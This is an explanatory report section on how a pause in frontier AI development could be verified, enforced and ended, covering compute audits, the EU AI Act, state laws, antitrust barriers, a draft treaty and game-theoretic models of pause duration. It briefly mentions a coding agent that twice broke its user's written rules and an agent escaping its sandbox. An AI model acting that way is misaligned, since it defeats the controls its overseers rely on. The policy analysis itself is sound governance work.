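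| Which uses were capability work | Project plans, job labels and the resulting code | How to classify work that serves both purposes |

**The end of training.** The training cluster's logs would show when each job stopped. If the company also deposited a fingerprint of the weights with the evaluator that day, it could not later pass off a different version as the finished model. But training has several stages, and someone would still have to decide which one must end before the wait begins. Suppose pretraining ended on 10 January, reinforcement learning on 1 March, and a small final adjustment on 12 March. A two-week wait would end on 24 January, 15 March or 26 March, depending on which date counts.

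Outsiders could not confirm a halt from what companies publish now. According to The Indian Express, METR's November report dated the completion of three unreleased Anthropic models only to the month, and two of them only to a two-month range. With a range that wide, outsiders might be unable to tell whether a 14-day wait had taken place.

An evaluator can check whether the rule applies to a new model by rerunning the tests and comparing the results with those of the company's earlier models. If the new model scores far higher than everything else on the market, the rule clearly applies. If it beats the company's last model by two points but trails a competitor's by one, the answer depends on whether the frontier means the company's own best model or the industry's, and on how much scores vary by chance. The evaluator also can't see competitors' unreleased models. It would be better to agree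 on a margin before training ends, or to apply the wait to every new large model, which would remove the question and add little burden.

The company's software should refuse any request to the new model from a capability team until 15 March, because telling the teams not to use it may not be enough. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that twice did something its user's written rules forbade, and concludes that rules are only requests unless code enforces them. The evaluator would inspect the software's block, try to get round it, and read the list of refused requests.

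The evaluator can then compare the logs with the compute the model actually used. Suppose the company assigned 2,000 chips to the model for the 14 days, which makes 672,000 chip-hours. Recorded jobs account for 650,000 and idle time for 10,000. The remaining 12,000 chip-hours are less than 2% of the total, but they are equivalent to about 36 chips running continuously for two weeks. That is more than four times the capacity that was enough for about half of the advances in Barnett's study, so the evaluator would have to ask for a better explanation than poor record-keeping. This check still covers only the chips the evaluator knows about.

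Saved output is harder to trace. A safety team might legitimately have the new model write 50,000 solutions to programming problems to see whether it cheats. If the solutions are in a shared folder, a capability team could train the old model on them without sending any requests to the new one. The evaluator would therefore have to track the files as well as the requests. Even then, a researcher who gets an idea from reading one of the solutions would leave no record of it.

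The evaluator depends most on judgement when sorting capability work from safety work. The company can make this easier by recording each project's purpose before the model is ready, so that people can't invent a safety purpose for a job they have already run. The evaluator can also check where the resulting code went. If a "safety" job produced a faster training routine that the capability team then adopted, the label was wrong or at least incomplete.

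There may be too many jobs to read. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 jobs labelled as safety work, and the company mislabelled 1% of them. If the evaluator picks *n* jobs at random and recognises a false label on sight, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 100 jobs the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. If examining a job properly takes an hour, 300 jobs would take each member of a six-person team about 50 hours, which is feasible for one promise at one company. But a random sample might well miss a single important violation, so the evaluator should also examine the largest jobs and those whose code ended up in training.

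Some cases will remain in dispute, such as code that speeds up both safety and capability experiments. The evaluator and the company could agree in advance that such code stays with the safety team until the wait is over. Otherwise the evaluator has to decide each case, and the public has to trust those decisions.

The evaluator could publish the result without revealing how to train a model. A short statement could give the three possible end dates, the date of the first capability job, the number of unexplained chip-hours, and the number of jobs whose classification was disputed. Anthropic's terms with METR seem to allow this, and checking commitments is part of the role Amodei described in September. But Anthropic has not publicly assigned anyone to check the 14 days.

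## How a halt could be enforced, and how long it could last

Enforcing a halt requires someone with the power to act when an inspector finds a broken promise. EU and US laws in place at the end of 2026 deal mainly with models that companies sell, but self-improvement happens before the sale. Companies could bind one another by contract if competition law allowed it, and states could sign a treaty if each had time to react when another cheated.

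### Powers that already exist

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems that learn. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

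These powers mostly don't cover work done before a model goes on the market, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development at that stage. Providers do have to assess risks that stem from development, so the Commission could ask a company that sells models in Europe how it uses them to build the next one. But it probably couldn't order the company to stop. If a company kept its best model for its own researchers and sold only older ones, the Commission could withdraw little besides those.

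California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers more of what companies do internally but has weaker penalties. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which would include using them for AI research. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so California could fine a company that wrote a waiting period into its framework and then ignored it. But companies don't have to include a waiting period, and $1 million is far less than a few weeks' lead over competitors is worth.

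New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Neither state requires a company to get permission before training a model or using one in its own research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The auditor could in principle examine internal research that the EU's strongest powers do not cover. But the accord provides no penalty if the auditor finds that a company has broken its commitments, and the company could simply leave.

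### Powers that governments could add

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the US government be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models, a power that it says goes beyond current law and the bills before Congress. Civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic lists automated AI research among the four risks the law should address, but the power to block applies to deployment, so it would not cover a model's use in its developer's own research.

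An order to stop internal training would close that gap, and Amodei's November principles include one. A licence would go further, because the company would need approval before it started. If nobody knows whether a run is dangerous, a company that needs a licence has to wait until the regulator is satisfied, whereas a company subject only to stop orders can continue until the regulator finds enough evidence to intervene, which is difficult if the company holds the evidence. The drawback of licensing is that it also delays harmless runs.

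Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause and lets them choose their own precautions. This gives them a reason to be careful even where regulators have not thought of a rule. But no company can pay for a very large disaster. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $20 billion. It would therefore take risks that it would refuse if it had to bear the full cost. Companies also pay only after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

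Control of chips is the only one of these powers that could physically stop a training run, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on it. The supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The treaty would let its technical body limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does. Chips could also include a remote off switch. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to power it down.

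Slow connections would do little to stop a finished model from designing its successor, because that work uses inference rather than training. Scher and colleagues thought this gap tolerable because models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing such research substantially. By late 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing research tasks that lasted days, so that assumption was no longer safe.

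### Why competition law may forbid a joint pause

Amodei's September plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step would include common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

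Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

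He applies this to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. To prove that the companies had an agreement, a prosecutor would use the same features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties.

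Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the companies. A company that tested this would risk years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead argued that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies. Anthropic had already asked regulators to clarify what cooperation the law permits, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate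 AI Safety Risks* (2025) records.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October 2026, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected the companies of wanting protection from new rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

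Kanter's answer fits the sharing of technical information better than it fits a joint pause. A 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity suggests that federal enforcers would seldom object if two companies told each other how an agent escaped from its sandbox. Mondaq notes that this statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and a joint pause would involve coordinating both.

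Government permission could take several forms:

| Form | What it would change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from federal agencies | Companies would know how those agencies view a pause | States and private parties could still sue |
| Justice Department review of one plan | Companies would learn whether the department intends to object to it | The same |
| Existing law on joint research | Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection | A commitment to slow down might fall outside it |
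| Exemption passed by Congress | A pause within its terms would be lawful | Companies could use a broad exemption to collude |
| Legal duty to stop at a threshold | Each company would be obeying the law, with no need for an agreement | Congress would have to set the threshold |

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. It would also require companies to stop, whereas an exemption would only allow them to. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation of all US frontier companies, which would cover those unwilling to cooperate. The article raises the familiar objection that heavy rules favour established companies like Anthropic, though a duty limited to the largest developers would burden newcomers only once they reached the frontier.

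On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or whether existing law could deal with it.

### From a question to an air strike

A national law cannot stop a foreign laboratory. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before somebody else did. Their treaty therefore has to deal with members that cheat and with countries that never joined. Its responses become more severe in stages:

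1. A member that suspects another asks for an explanation. The other government must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days.
2. If that does not settle the matter, inspectors can visit the suspected site. The host must let them in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect.
3. If the Executive Council, which governs the treaty, finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
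4. As a last resort, members may take "protective actions". These include cyberattacks to sabotage development, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres.

A protective action requires credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. It must be proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacker may not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. The council reviews whether the action was justified.

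The second and fourth stages are the weak points. The council decides on inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the US and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own soil unless an accused member has to abstain. In the fourth stage, one state can judge the evidence and attack before the council has reviewed anything. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attack on a Chinese or American data centre would risk a nuclear war, so the threat of force is less credible against the two countries that matter most than against a smaller one.

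A member may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and protective actions remain possible after it leaves. If the country complied, this would prevent it from building up chips under the treaty and then leaving to use them, but a government that had decided to race to develop AI would have a reason not to comply.

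Diplomacy had not come close to any of this by the end of 2026. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The channel could be useful if AI agents from one country broke into systems in the other, but neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may train.

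### Why time to respond runs out

Deterrence depends on catching a violation early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time there would be. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader.

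If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it takes longer than six months to catch up. Let *G* be the gap in capability, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* the follower's progress from its own research, taken here as constant. The catch-up time in months is

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ.

If diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, a six-month lead gives the leader about 12 months. Gan's starting figures, the fourfold ratio and the six-month lead, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

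Now suppose both countries pause. The gap stays the same, but each country goes on installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles every twelve. A follower that starts cheating in the second year begins with the same model as before but has far more chips to improve it with. The leader therefore has less time to find out and restart its own programme:

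| Months into the pause | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months the follower needs to catch up | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Monitoring needed (expected detections per month) | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.067 |

The second row follows from what each country stands to gain. In Gan's example, a country gets 3.2 units of value if it cheats and the other does not respond, 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught in time ends up in a race. If monitoring detects cheating at a rate of *m* per month and the time available is *w* months, the chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

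*mw* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

If the time to respond halves, monitoring must become twice as intensive. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains from the agreement. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the number of detections per month, so the two can afford at most 0.056 detections per month. At that rate they need at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time drops to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

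### The three results and their assumptions

Gan's baseline for a planned 36-month pause is 18.9 months. The other results come from two separate changes to that baseline.

In the first, the follower also commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify that it does. This lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a response time of 5.4 months is enough, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

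In the second, monitoring costs half as much. The countries can then watch each other closely enough to manage with about 3.5 months, and the agreement lasts until month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that because the remaining pause is shorter than the time a cheat would need to catch up, not because the agreement breaks down.

An agreement that meets Gan's condition may still fail, because the condition only ensures that cheating is a bad bet on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheat has a 68% chance of catching up before anyone notices, and a government that misjudged the odds or liked to gamble might still cheat.

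The dates also move a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the baseline | When the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Until month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower's time to react to a cheating leader also shrinks | Until month 12.4 |
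| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The game uses the much higher risks of the underlying scenario | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

In the last row's scenario, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race sufficiently less dangerous.

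Gan acknowledges that the values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, and that overtaking the other country's frozen model is decisive, although in his simulation the leader, once it restarts, still reaches the most advanced level first. The paper does not appear to have been peer reviewed. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and takes responsibility for the result.

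The mechanism in Gan's model is more useful than the dates because it does not depend on the exact payoffs, only on computing power continuing to grow while AI models stay the same. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a possible remedy, which is to let the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. A pause that does not limit chip production costs less at first but becomes harder to enforce every month.

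Gan also tests a rule much like the waiting period that Amodei wants in law, under which researchers must use a model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68% when the leader is considered alone. But if a foreign follower keeps racing, it raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader mostly at the end, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. These numbers are as uncertain as the others, but they give some support to the objection that a national speed limit can backfire, and some reason to negotiate with the follower at the same time.

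### What would end a halt

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine learning conference ICML, examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment. They mostly set out how a country can leave, and none specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. Omitting this from an AI treaty would be serious, because governments may refuse to start a halt if they can't see how it would end.

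Finke compares seven ways to relax or end a limit on training compute. He grades each one for accuracy, meaning how well it would track whether AI development had become safe.

| What ends the halt | Who decides | How it can fail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | All members together | The halt outlasts the danger | Medium |
| A fixed date | Members vote on an extension | Companies prepare to race as soon as it expires | Low |
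| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Each country for itself | Others dispute the reason, or follow it out | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Whoever records the incidents | Somebody stages an incident, or new models are riskier than old ones | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | The countries that must set it up | They never agree, or one essential country holds out | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | Experts, or tests agreed in advance | Governments reject the experts' view, or companies aim only to pass the tests | High |
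| Conditions written later | A new organisation proposes them and members agree | They reach no agreement by the deadline | Not graded |

Progress in safety gets the best grade as a condition for lifting a limit, but it is hard to test. Finke describes one attempt in which paid testers tried to make a model produce harmful content. After 3,000 hours, none had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have lifted the limit too early.

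A panel of experts could use broader evidence, but governments that worried more about unemployment or military balance might not accept its judgment of the overall risk of catastrophe. Finke suggests that the panel could instead judge whether a list of specific problems, agreed in advance, had been solved, although solving them all would not prove that the list was complete.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A member that wanted to resume building therefore seems able to end the halt after five years by refusing both the conditions and the extension. As a possible remedy, Finke mentions letting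 a chosen group of members decide.

He would let a country withdraw with four months' notice, instead of the draft treaty's 12. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took roughly that long, and members would need to be able to react if an outsider started building one. A longer notice period protects the remaining members from a departing one. Which risk is greater depends on whether the most dangerous rival is inside or outside the treaty.

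Finke's five years are more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's baseline. If Gan's mechanism is right, a five-year halt would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips. Without either, it could collapse long before the new organisation had finished writing its conditions.
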